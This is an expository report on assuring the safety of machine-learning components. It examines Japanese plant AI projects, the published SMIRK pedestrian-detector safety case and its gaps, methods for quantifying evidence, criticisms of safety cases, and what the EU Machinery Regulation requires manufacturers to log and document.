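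The ENEOS system is the only one of the seven that changes the plant's settings without an operator's decision. In its overview of AI in plants, the Liaison Council expected AI mainly to support human decisions for the time being, which fits the other six. ENEOS kept its interlocks and safety valves, and operators still monitor the plant. The project also required the system to report when conditions fall outside those it was trained on. This detector can fail, and the project treated one kind of failure, missing unfamiliar conditions, as a safety matter. An operator who sees no warning might assume that the model was trained on the current conditions.

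The Yokogawa and JSR model learned by trial and error on a simulator (reinforcement learning), and the developers tested it on a year of data from the real plant. Those data show what happened under the operators' settings, but not what temperature or pressure would have followed if the model had chosen differently. The test can therefore show whether the model's suggestions look reasonable, while most of the evidence about their effects has to come from the simulator or from operators trying them. For this reason, the guideline's checklist includes thorough verification of the simulator.

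Yokogawa's pipe-wall project uses two models in sequence. The first estimates today's thickness from process data such as flow and pressure, and the second uses that estimate to forecast the thickness 30 days later. The Council's FAQ says that plants should assess each AI individually and gives no special rule for cases where one AI's output is another's input. Suppose a pipe is 4.0 mm thick and will lose 0.3 mm over the next 30 days. If the first model estimates 4.4 mm and the second predicts the loss correctly, the engineer sees a forecast of 4.1 mm for a pipe that will be 3.7 mm thick. Testing the forecasting model on measured thicknesses would miss this error, so the plant also needs a record of how the two models perform together.

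The summary does not show how well any of the seven systems works. It gives no error rates, test-case counts or AISL for any project. Many of the goals are to keep errors "within certain limits" or "below certain limits", and JGC's goal for early warning has an empty circle where the number of hours should be. The summary also gives few details of safeguards. JGC names its existing corrosion calculations as the external safety mechanism, but the diagrams for the other six projects only repeat general examples such as "monitoring with rule-based indicators". The summary describes benefits confidently, including "decisions of high accuracy" at all times, but gives no measurements to support them. A safety department or regulator would need to work from the completed records, which the Council published separately.

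### How Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC graded corrosion

Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC wanted to find corrosion where pipes rest on their supporting beams. Inspectors had to walk a very large area looking for damage that is hard to notice. They judged it by qualitative criteria, so the results depended on each inspector's skill.

In the new system, an inspector photographs the contact point with a tablet. The sample screen in the Liaison Council's summary shows the inspection date and a pipe number, which would let an investigator match a later leak to the photograph. The screen does not show which version of the model graded the photograph, so the plant would have to log that elsewhere.

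The model grades each photograph A, B or C. A means that the plant must respond, B that it must follow up, and C that there is no problem. A maintenance engineer looks at the photographs graded A or B and decides whether to inspect the pipe on site. Inspectors also continue their usual patrols.

| True condition | Model gives A | Model gives B | Model gives C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, response required | Correct | Engineer sees the photograph but may act too slowly | Corrosion missed |
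| B, follow-up required | Engineer may act sooner than necessary | Correct | Corrosion missed |
| C, no problem | Unnecessary check | Unnecessary check | Correct |

The project's safety goal is to minimise the rate at which the model grades a part C when it should be A or B, including when lighting or other photographic conditions vary. Its performance goal is to keep unnecessary checks within certain limits. Neither goal covers confusion between A and B. This omission is defensible as long as an engineer looks at every photograph graded A or B and can correct the grade, but it would matter if the plant began to schedule repairs from the grades alone.

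Combining A and B in one error rate can also hide the worst mistakes. Suppose the developers test the model on 30 parts that need a response and 270 that need a follow-up, and it wrongly gives a C to three of the 30 and none of the 270. The combined miss rate is 1 per cent, but the model has missed 10 per cent of the most serious corrosion. The safety department should ask for the two rates separately.

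The engineer opens only the photographs graded A or B, so the patrol is the human check on parts graded C. How much protection it adds depends on whether the inspectors and the model miss the same parts. Suppose 200 contact points are corroded, the model wrongly grades 10 of them C, and a patrol misses 40. If the errors are unrelated, the patrol would miss about two of the model's 10. If the patrol misses the same corrosion as the model, all 10 go undetected.

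Some overlap seems likely because the project built its model from experienced inspectors' results, so the model may have learned to miss what they missed. Rust hidden between the pipe and the beam is also hard for anyone to see, in a photograph or on site. A plant could measure the overlap by removing or lifting a sample of pipes and examining the surfaces underneath, though this would be slow and expensive.

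An inspector on patrol may also find corrosion at a point that the model graded C, a miss that the engineer at the screen could not have seen. If the inspector records the pipe number and date, the plant can use such cases to estimate how often the model fails in service. The estimate would be incomplete because it would leave out corrosion that both the model and the inspector missed.

All of this would change if people stopped checking the parts graded C. According to a note on the project's diagram, the model's decision would then take effect either without a check (presumably for a C) or after a person confirms it (presumably for an A or B). The plant might then need a SIL assessment, as with the drone photographs.

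The project has an incentive to make this change. Its expected benefits include less work for inspectors, who would no longer check large areas point by point, and double-checking by patrols that continue as before. A plant can have both for a while, but the project hopes to save work by reducing those patrols. For such plans, the Council's FAQ advises companies to assess the system as they will use it now, consider in advance how the AISL would rise if they later reduced human involvement, and note this in the template's remarks column. A manager who proposes to end the patrols can then see from the note that the original approval depended on them.

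### Persuading people inside the company

In the interviews behind the guideline, one plant owner said that a shutdown caused by faulty AI could injure people and cost a great deal, so the departments concerned would agree to AI only after a demanding reliability assessment. The owner found this assessment difficult to provide. An AI vendor had trouble convincing plant owners that its products were reliable and expected a guideline to help because customers could refer to it. These few selected comments predate the guideline, so they explain why companies wanted it but not whether it worked.

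The ministries' overview of a collection of 12 plant AI projects, published by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, describes an AI developer that was considering building its AI according to the guideline and telling plant operators that it had done so. A safety department could use that statement as a promise about process, but could not learn from it how many faults the model misses.

That number is hard to find because plants have so few serious accidents to test on. The overview describes two ways around this. In one, developers ran their system in a working plant and, after a warning, kept the plant running until the fault occurred. This can confirm that a warning was right, but a responsible operator would do it only for faults with mild consequences. In the other, developers reproduced small, well-understood faults, such as clogging or a loss of grease, and checked whether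 the model detected them. Success is encouraging, but a model that detects a clogged filter may still miss the beginnings of a rupture. A record of either kind of test should list the faults it included, so that nobody takes a result for minor faults as proof that the system can detect major ones.

Field staff also have to be persuaded. They or their managers review nine of the 14 steps, and staff supply data and help with labelling, so a project can suffer if they cooperate reluctantly. In one inspection project in the overview, workers objected to new devices and procedures for their outdoor work, which they were good at and which made up about 60 per cent of the job. The developers won them over by instead automating the indoor work of sorting data, making diagnoses and writing reports, where staff often made mistakes. The developers also designed a reporting tool simple enough not to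 add to the workload.

### Justifying a new inspection method to the authorities

Following the guideline does not exempt a plant from any legal duty. A 2005 ministerial notification specified standards from the High Pressure Gas Safety Institute of Japan for safety inspections of high-pressure gas equipment. Under the rules in force when the Liaison Council published the second edition in 2021, an operator with what the industry called Super Certification could use its own inspection method if it judged the method good enough to reveal damage, deformation and other abnormalities.

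This freedom changes what the operator has to record. A plant that uses the standard method can show that it followed the instructions, but a certified site that replaces part of that method with a corrosion model has to show that the model finds the corrosion it needs to find. The most direct evidence would come from having inspectors examine the same pipes by the standard method and the new one, without seeing each other's results, and recording every disagreement. The Mitsubishi Chemical arrangement could produce much of this evidence while patrols and photographs continue side by side, whereas a site that drops its old method on the first day can't make the comparison.

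Another public body, Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE, 2022), proposed using the template when its committee on smart safety technology judges products that use AI. Applicants whose technology had not yet been tried in the field would check their own systems against the template and submit the result in place of field evidence. For technology with field data, NITE expected developers to have measured the rate of wrong judgements, and use of the guideline was optional. Since applicants complete the template themselves, an evaluator learns what they considered and can ask for proof, but cannot treat the answers as test results.

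NITE also proposed that it would generally not evaluate the performance of commercial AI software used in field-tested products, because it regarded this as the manufacturer's responsibility. It would examine the design of software that applicants had developed or modified, and the origin and coverage of the training data. The Liaison Council is stricter, and states in its FAQ that a plant must assess a pre-trained model in the same way as any other, since conventional methods cannot establish whether its outputs are reliable. The Council's position is more useful to a plant owner, who will have to deal with a leak even if another company built the model.

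Under the Petroleum Association of Japan's *セルフ給油所における条件付自動制御装置を使用する監視システムの実装に係る業界ガイドライン*, KHK, the body behind the petrol-station study, tests whether AI systems that supervise self-service customers meet set requirements. The plant guideline has no such outside examiner, and the plant owner and its suppliers can complete all 14 steps themselves. This may be partly because many petrol stations can use the same system for the same task, whereas each plant has its own pipes, chemicals and safeguards. An examiner could still check the parts that plant models have in common, such as how the developers separated training photographs from test photographs.

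There is less evidence about use in ordinary plants. METI says more than 1,300 people registered for an online seminar on the first edition in January 2021, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare said in a summary of the second edition that use was growing. Neither shows how many plants completed a template or whether accidents became rarer. Kawai and colleagues adapted the method for the nuclear industry, but six of the ten authors, including Kawai, worked at Mitsubishi Research Institute, which had helped to draft the original. Their adaptation is therefore little evidence of how outsiders judge the guideline.

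### What a plant could tell its neighbours

The ministries' overview, published by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, lists the difficulty of explaining the safety of AI to local governments and residents among the obstacles to its use. The guideline says that plants should show these groups evidence that they developed and operate AI properly. But none of the 14 steps assigns anyone to write that explanation, and the suggested reviewers all belong to the plant owner or its contractors. The seven project summaries do not mention residents.

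They do contain material for an explanation that residents would understand without any knowledge of machine learning. At a public meeting, a manager at a plant with the Mitsubishi Chemical system could say that a model grades photographs of places where pipes rest on beams, that an engineer looks at every photograph the model marks as showing corrosion, and that inspectors still walk the site in case the model misses something.

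They would probably then ask how often the model misses corrosion, what would leak if it did, and whether anybody outside the company has checked. The manager could answer the first question with patrol results, for example that inspectors found corrosion at four of 1,000 points the model had passed. To be honest, the manager would have to add that this figure leaves out corrosion the inspectors also missed. To say what would leak, the manager would need the plant's own risk analysis, which names the substance in the pipe and the safeguards that would contain it. The manager could name a regulator or independent engineer as an outside checker only if one had read the file.

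The plant would also have to keep the explanation up to date. If it later ended the inspectors' patrols to save work, residents who remembered the meeting would wrongly believe that safeguard was still in place. Step 14 tells staff to update the model and the equipment around it. A plant that has made promises to its neighbours could add a line to the template recording what it told them, and check that line whenever the system or the way people use it changes.

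## A published safety case for a pedestrian detector

The summaries of the Japanese projects explain how companies meant to make their models safe but give no error rates. A Swedish research project published the requirements, images, program, trained model, test results and safety argument for SMIRK, a system that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in its path. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the system's ML component and concludes that the component met every requirement. The project published enough for readers to check that conclusion, and the numbers do not fully support it.

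SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar detects an object, the program works out how soon the car will hit it if neither changes course or speed. If that time is less than four seconds, an ML detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a second ML model, the monitor, checks whether the object resembles those in the training images. Simple rules then check that the detection makes physical sense, for example that the pedestrian is not flying. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks, and always at full power.

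### How AMLAS builds the argument

The project followed AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). Each stage ends with a written argument, and the six arguments and their evidence form the safety case for the ML component.

| Stage | Main records | What a reviewer can ask |
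|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the ML component; the safety requirements the component must meet | What harm can a wrong output cause? |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of expert review or simulation | Would a model that met these numbers be safe enough? |
| 3. Data | Data requirements with reasons; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | Do the data match the place of use? |
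| 4. Learning | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | Why this model and these settings? |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers have not seen; a log showing that the testers were independent | Does the model work on new cases? |
| 6. Deployment | Test scenarios and results for the whole system; a log of expected errors | What happens when the model is wrong? |

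Developers use one data set to build the model and a second to test it themselves. They must not see the third, the verification data, because they could then fix individual failures without fixing the underlying weakness. The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, including rare combinations of difficult conditions.

AMLAS teams draw their arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. A broad claim at the top branches into narrower ones until each rests on a document, such as a test report. The diagram also shows assumptions, including one near the top that the safety requirements given to the ML component are correct. The safety case for the whole system has to prove that assumption, so even a flawless AMLAS file gives little assurance if the hazard analysis overlooked a danger.

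### From the braking rule to the test images

SMIRK's top requirement is to start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The system can violate this requirement by missing a pedestrian or by "ghost braking", the team's term for braking for something else. At a hazard workshop, the team judged that missing a pedestrian would probably be more severe, but that the driver could still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

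The team turned the "if" half of the rule into a requirement for the ML component, which must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once a collision is less than four seconds away. Since no detector is perfect, the team added numerical limits. For example, the component may miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy.

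The 93 per cent figure comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues confirmed by experiment that SMIRK could reach it, but this does not show that 93 per cent is safe enough. A company's safety department would want the figure derived from an acceptable rate of injuries.

The data requirements state that the images must show every type of pedestrian in the operating setting, at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. The simulator's catalogue had eight human figures, and the team simulated the same 616 walks with each, for a total of 4,928. In 560 of the 616 walks, the figure crosses the road, and in the other 56 it moves along the road towards the car or away from it. The team also recorded 100 runs with five plain shapes, as examples of objects that should not trigger braking.

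| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The internal test set has 139,526 images and the verification set 208,884. Keeping the pedestrian figures separate makes the test more demanding, because the detector has to recognise people it has not seen, but it also means the detector was trained on no children or construction workers. AMLAS requires evidence that each data set meets the data requirements. SMIRK's argument includes that claim for all three sets, but the development set cannot meet the requirement to show every type of pedestrian.

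The team trained YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used object detector, on the development images. The detector draws a box around each possible pedestrian and gives it a confidence score. The team set the minimum score for a detection at 0.448 because this kept false detections in the development data to about one per 1,000 images. Engineers from a company that had not helped build the model then ran the verification tests.

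Within 50 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in 165 of 87,012 images, or 0.2 per cent. This result supports the claim that the detector meets the 7 per cent limit. That claim supports the broader claim that the component identifies pedestrians, which supports the braking rule. But the figure is for the detector without its monitor, and the car brakes only if the monitor accepts the detection.

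### The monitor and the construction worker

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. It learned to do this with images from the development set, so it should rebuild a familiar pedestrian well and an unfamiliar object badly. SMIRK crops the image to the detector's box, stretches the crop to the proportions of an average pedestrian and passes it to the autoencoder. If the average squared difference between the crop and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and leaves the braking to the driver.

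An earlier version of the monitor examined the whole image. It showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but could not pick out the shapes, because the background obscured the difference. The monitor is also unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object in all later images.

The table gives the results that Borg and colleagues report for the verification data.

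| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

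On its own, the detector produces too many false detections. Adding the monitor fixes this, but the system then misses pedestrians too often to meet the last requirement as written. That requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences. The results table uses a limit of 3 per cent, and the paper gives no reason for the change. The combined system had met both requirements on the internal test data, so the problem appeared only in the independent verification.

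The monitor's mistakes mostly involve the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification set. Across all distances, the monitor raised the number of misses from 4,255 to 7,017. Misses of male pedestrians rose from 54 to 2,600, which accounts for 92 per cent of the increase, while misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87. The monitor was trained on people in casual and business dress, so the construction worker's clothes were probably too different from its training data.

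According to the published counts, the combined SMIRK system made 2,927 misses within 50 metres. The boy accounts for 249 of them and the woman for at most 87, which leaves at least 2,591 for the worker. He should appear in about 29,000 of the images, since all three pedestrians made the same walks. By this estimate, SMIRK misses him in roughly 9 per cent of those images, which is above the 7 per cent limit. The component is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

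SMIRK performs worst for people who work on roads, but the paper does not mention this. It singles out children as the most troublesome group and shows that SMIRK meets its main limits for them. A safety department that read only the overall miss rate of 3.2 per cent would approve the system without learning about its weakness with road workers.

### What the simulated drives add

The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian and 13 towards a shape, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10 per cent in speeds, distances and other values. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes.

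In the original 25 drives, the car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking hardly reduced its speed. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. Neither collision violates the top requirement, under which SMIRK must brake but need not avoid every collision.

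The construction worker appears in four of the 25 drives, or eight tests counting repeats, and SMIRK braked in all eight. But if the monitor prevented braking in one encounter out of ten, SMIRK would still have a 43 per cent chance of passing all eight tests, assuming they were independent.

According to the paper, the 25 drives provide pairwise coverage, but they cannot, because the test plan lists six human figures and five directions of movement, which make 30 pairs, and each drive covers only one. Some combinations may be unrealistic, but a child could walk straight towards a car on a real road, and no drive includes this. Only the woman in business clothes moves straight towards the car, in the drive where braking hardly helped.

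SMIRK's operating setting is also very narrow. It covers a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The simulated scenes vary little apart from the clouds. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and all the shapes share a different, simpler signature. The safety case therefore offers hardly any evidence about a deer, a plastic bag or a person lying in the road.

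No regulator has approved SMIRK for use, and Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the project removed most records of which partner had done what, which makes the case less useful as an evidence trail. None of the partners volunteered to host the project's 185 gigabytes of data permanently, but AI Sweden, the national AI centre, eventually agreed to do so.

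### Adding evidence from operation

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) combine test results with three other factors in one calculation: the system may be used in places its developers never tested, other equipment may catch some of its errors, and some test labels may be wrong. Their example is a component that detects stop signs on German roads. It must not fail dangerously, by missing a sign without warning the car, in more than 0.2 per cent of cases.

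Let m be the highest miss rate consistent with the tests, and o the share of uses outside the tested setting. Let c be the share of misses that a check catches during operation, and g the share of out-of-setting uses that the system detects. The probability of a dangerous failure is then at most

m(1 − o − c) + o(1 − g).

Strictly, the first bracket should be (1 − o)(1 − c), but the difference is negligible here. The formula makes the worst-case assumption that every undetected use in an unfamiliar setting is a failure. The table shows how each new piece of evidence changes the miss rate that the tests must support.

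| Evidence added | Highest acceptable miss rate, m |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% |
| One use in 2,000 is outside the tested setting | 0.15% |
| A check during operation catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning detects nearly all uses outside Germany, which are half of the out-of-setting uses | 0.25% |
| One test label in 1,000 may be wrong | 0.15% |

The 30 per cent is deliberately cautious. In the example, the check catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5 per cent, but a sample that small supports only 30 per cent at the required confidence of 99.99 per cent. Allowing for wrong labels makes the test much stricter. With tests alone, the component must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 images of stop signs. If one label in 1,000 may be wrong, it must miss fewer than 64.

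The result is less certain than it appears from its decimal places. If two limits each hold with 99.99 per cent confidence, the guaranteed confidence that both hold is only 99.98 per cent. The share of uses outside the tested setting also depends partly on expert judgement, which has no statistical confidence level.

This calculation would give SMIRK's monitor no credit for catching missed pedestrians, because the monitor runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian and so can add misses but never catch one. Its value lies in preventing ghost braking, which is also hard to quantify. Kläs and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably quantify how well advanced detectors of unfamiliar input work, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. They recommend such detectors as a last line of defence but would leave them out of the numerical argument. SMIRK's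 monitor rejected every cube, cone, sphere and pyramid, but that is weak evidence that it would reject a deer.

The miss rate also depends on which pedestrians the car encounters. Engineers call the expected mix of inputs the operational profile. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine this profile with evidence of a model's robustness to small input changes to estimate the probability that it will misclassify a random input in operation.

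SMIRK's miss rate depends on the profile. Construction workers make up a third of the pedestrians in its verification set, and the combined system misses about 3.4 per cent of all pedestrians within 50 metres. It would miss fewer than 1 per cent if only one pedestrian in 100 were a construction worker, and about 9 per cent at roadworks, where almost all pedestrians are construction workers. A regulator therefore needs to know which roads the operator plans to use the system on, as well as the test result.

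### Arguing against the safety case

One way to find such weaknesses is to write objections, which engineers call defeaters, into the safety case itself. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British safety consultancy Adelard, included defeaters in a set of templates for autonomous systems written for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true.

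The worker's estimated miss rate of 9 per cent is a rebutting defeater for the claim that SMIRK identifies pedestrians whatever their appearance, because it is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is that the verification images show only three people. The more than 200,000 images are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 1,848 walks by those three figures, and successive images in a walk are nearly identical.

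The team could answer the first objection by retraining the monitor with pictures of work clothes and testing it on workers who were not in the training data, or by excluding roadworks from the permitted use. To answer the second, the team needs more people, preferably real ones, as more walks by the same three figures would not help. The file should keep both objections alongside the responses so that a later reviewer can judge whether the responses were good enough.

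Bloomfield and colleagues list common defeaters for an ML sensor, with possible remedies. When the simulation may be unrealistic, developers can use simulations with different levels of realism and run focused trials on the difficult aspects. When the tests may have missed critical situations, developers can recreate faults from known incidents. When conditions may change over time, they can keep collecting data and regularly reassess the results. The list also includes choosing measures that do not reflect safety, as with the single miss rate that hid the construction worker.

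It is harder to say how much confidence should remain after a team has answered the objections, or "defeaters". Bloomfield and colleagues call this a research topic and expect that in many situations people will simply judge whether the remaining doubts matter. A team also can't prove that it has found every defeater. Adelard held two workshops where defence staff and outside experts looked for them, and this should turn up more than the developers would find alone.

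### The case against safety cases

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in the Nimrod Review in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up in the years before the accident, had missed the danger. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe, and preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

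Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, described a more general problem with safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson argued that engineers learn more by trying to show how a system could be unsafe.

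The gaps in SMIRK's safety case are the kind that confirmation bias would produce, though it is impossible to tell whether it did. The looser limit turned a failure into a pass, and the paper discussed the group with reassuring results. The gaps could also be oversights in a large file, since AMLAS calls for 34 records even for a system that has to deal with one pedestrian on an empty road.

Reviewers can easily miss errors in a file of that size. One SMIRK table gives 2,972 misses within 50 metres and another gives 2,927. Adding the misses to the correct detections shows that 2,927 is right. Somebody probably copied the other number from the row for 80 metres. This error doesn't affect any conclusion, but the change from 1 to 3 per cent does. The project's two formal inspections, with reviewers from its own partner organisations, covered the requirements and the data specification but not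 the test results.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write them. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep them, but recommended renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and the work of people who know the system. Two other answers to confirmation bias are defeaters and the requirement, described earlier, that developers presume their system unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise. Lee and colleagues add that debates about AI often rely on guesses about how severe a harm might be, and that a safety case makes people state their claims, evidence and points of comparison.

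SMIRK offers some support for this reply. From a test report alone, readers would have learned that 2.3 per cent of sequences contained two or more misses, but few would have known whether that was good. They can see the mistake because the safety case also contains the requirement. But they still have to compare two distant parts of a long document, and most companies do not publish their safety cases.

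A fair test would give two groups of reviewers the same evidence with the same hidden faults, give only one group the structured argument, and count the faults each group found. Neither SMIRK nor AMLAS came with such a test. Borg and colleagues evaluated their safety case through workshops and peer review, while Hawkins and colleagues planned to validate their method with case studies. Case studies can show that engineers can follow a method, but not that reviewers who use it find more faults. A regulator that requires a safety case therefore relies mainly on experience and professional judgement.

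### Newer templates for AI

Recent work extends safety cases to AI systems that are much less predictable than a pedestrian detector. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), a group that includes several AMLAS researchers proposed an argument for the whole system that considers safety together with ethical questions such as privacy and fairness. An AMLAS case for an ML component can form part of this argument. SMIRK's miss rate for the worker would then be a fairness question as well as a technical result, because one group of people bears most of the added risk.

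Lee and colleagues wrote their 2026 templates for systems whose abilities developers discover only after training, including generative models and agents. They distinguish claims that a system has some property, claims that it stays within a limit, and claims about what it can or cannot do. SMIRK's 7 per cent limit is an example of the second type. The developer of a general-purpose model might instead claim that the model cannot help someone carry out a cyberattack, and support this with tests of its abilities.

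The templates also cover systems for which nobody has a reliable set of correct answers. SMIRK's simulator records exactly where each pedestrian is, so the team can count every miss. In the paper's case study, a government office uses AI to evaluate tenders and has no such record of the right decision. Developers of such systems often argue by comparison, for example that the AI does no worse than the existing process. This argument is weaker, especially if nobody measured how good the existing process was.

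Lee and colleagues also propose software to help people build safety cases, check them and store the verified versions. The checking tool would look for gaps and inconsistencies, and could have flagged that SMIRK's requirement allowed 1 per cent while its results table allowed 3 per cent. People would still have had to decide whether missing 7 per cent of pedestrians is acceptable. Those who live or work beside the road have a stake in that decision, but the proposed registry of verified cases would serve government agencies and oversight bodies.

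## What EU machinery law requires to be recorded

The SMIRK team chose to publish its evidence and never had to satisfy a regulator. A manufacturer that sells a machine-learning safety component for machinery in the EU must compile a file of evidence, but it has to show most of that file only to the authorities and an outside assessor. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets what the file must contain. The regulation replaces a directive from 2006.

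In one example, a camera is mounted above an industrial robot. An ML model checks each image for people, and the system stops the robot when someone comes too close. The camera's manufacturer trains the model, freezes its weights and sells the camera to factories as a separate product. The camera is a safety component under the Regulation because it performs a safety function, its failure endangers people, it is sold separately, and the robot can run without it. If a robot maker built the same model into its own robot, the special rules on learned safety functions would cover only that part of the robot.

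### What the machine has to log

Section 1.1.9 of the Regulation's Annex III, which lists the essential health and safety requirements, requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make this information easily accessible at all times. For the camera, this should include the version of the trained model, because the camera needs the model to detect people. But the section does not mention trained models, and a manufacturer that displayed only the version number of the surrounding program would leave the model unidentified.

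The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software, legitimate or not, and of changes to its configuration. Suppose a technician finds that the robot stops too often and sets the camera to stop it when a person is 1.5 metres away instead of 2. The robot then has about 0.3 seconds less to stop before a person walking at 1.6 metres per second reaches it. The evidence collected under section 1.1.9 should show this change.

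Section 1.2.1 adds two logs with fixed retention periods. One covers interventions and any safety software uploaded after the machine reaches the market. The other covers data on safety-related decisions and is required only for control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour, a term whose meaning lawyers and engineers disagree about.

| Record | Minimum period | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety software now on the machine | At all times | No restriction stated |
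| Interventions and later versions of safety software | Five years after each upload | A national authority that gives reasons |
| Data on safety-related decisions | One year after collection | A national authority that gives reasons |
| Technical documentation | Ten years after the product reaches the market | Market surveillance authorities |

These periods can leave gaps. Suppose a factory uploads version 2 of the camera's software in March 2028. In February 2033, the camera fails to stop the robot and a worker loses a finger. The factory replaces version 2 with version 3 in April, and an investigator arrives in May. The five-year period for the version 2 entry ended in March. The decision data from February should still exist, but they show which model produced them only if the manufacturer included a version number, which the Regulation does not expressly require.

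The Regulation also does not specify what counts as data on a decision. A model that checks 30 camera images per second around the clock makes about 946 million decisions a year. At 100 bytes each, a year of outputs takes about 95 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Keeping every image as well, at 100 kilobytes each, would take about 95 terabytes. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to keep only the outputs. But if the model misses a worker, its output is the same as for an empty floor, and without the image nobody can tell whether the worker was visible.

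A cheaper design would keep all images for 24 hours, about 260 gigabytes, and let staff save them after an accident. This would preserve the most important evidence, provided that somebody saves it within a day. The design would be unlawful if the images themselves are decision data, because the camera would then have to keep all of them for a year.

### The file behind the CE marking

Before selling the camera, the manufacturer must compile technical documentation, have the camera assessed where the law requires it, and attach the CE marking, which indicates that the product meets EU requirements. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, and the right-hand column applies the main items to the camera.

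| Required content | What it could mean for the camera |
|---|---|
| Complete description and intended use | Types of robot, distances and lighting |
| Risk assessment, protective measures and remaining risks | What happens if the model misses someone |
| Drawings, circuits and explanations | Optics, processor and the wiring of the stop signal |
| Standards or other specifications applied | Rules for sensors that detect people |
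| Results of calculations, tests and inspections | Miss rates and stopping times |
| Controls on production | Checks that every camera contains the approved model |
| Instructions for use | Mounting height and conditions to avoid |
| Source code or programming logic of safety software | The program that runs the model and sends the stop signal |
| General description of the system, data, development, testing and validation | Where the training images came from and how the developers tested the model |

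Manufacturers have to hand over source code or programming logic only if an authority gives reasons and needs it to check compliance. Such access is of limited use for this camera because the European Union defines source code as the currently installed software, written in a programming language that humans can understand. That definition covers the camera's program but not its weights, which determine whom it will miss.

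An authority could argue that the weights belong to the "programming logic", which the Regulation does not define. It could also rely on Article 10, which more broadly requires manufacturers to supply all the information necessary to demonstrate conformity. It may need that duty to obtain old software too, because after an update the version that was running during an accident is no longer "currently installed".

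The last item in the table comes closest to requiring the records that an ML component needs, but it is weak. It applies "where appropriate" to sensor-fed, remotely driven or autonomous machinery whose safety depends on sensor data, and it requires only a general description, not the data or the labelling rules. A manufacturer might try to satisfy it by writing one page stating that the model learned from 200,000 factory images. This would not have exposed SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker. The test results could expose a similar weakness in the camera, but only if the manufacturer reported them separately for different kinds of clothing.

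The factory's own safety department has no right under Article 10 to see this file. It receives the manufacturer's declaration that the product conforms and the instructions, which must explain the remaining risks. Where applicable, the manufacturer must also let users test the safety functions. Staff could walk towards the robot and check that it stops, but 20 successful walks would support only the claim that it fails to detect a person less than about 14 per cent of the time. A department that wants the manufacturer's test report should ask for it in the purchase contract.

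### Logs kept only for the authorities

Both logs in section 1.2.1 exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The restriction may protect workers, because a year of decision data from a camera could show which of them entered the robot's area, when and how often, and an employer might use it to discipline them. It also benefits manufacturers, because competitors and claimants cannot use the Regulation to obtain details of the model.

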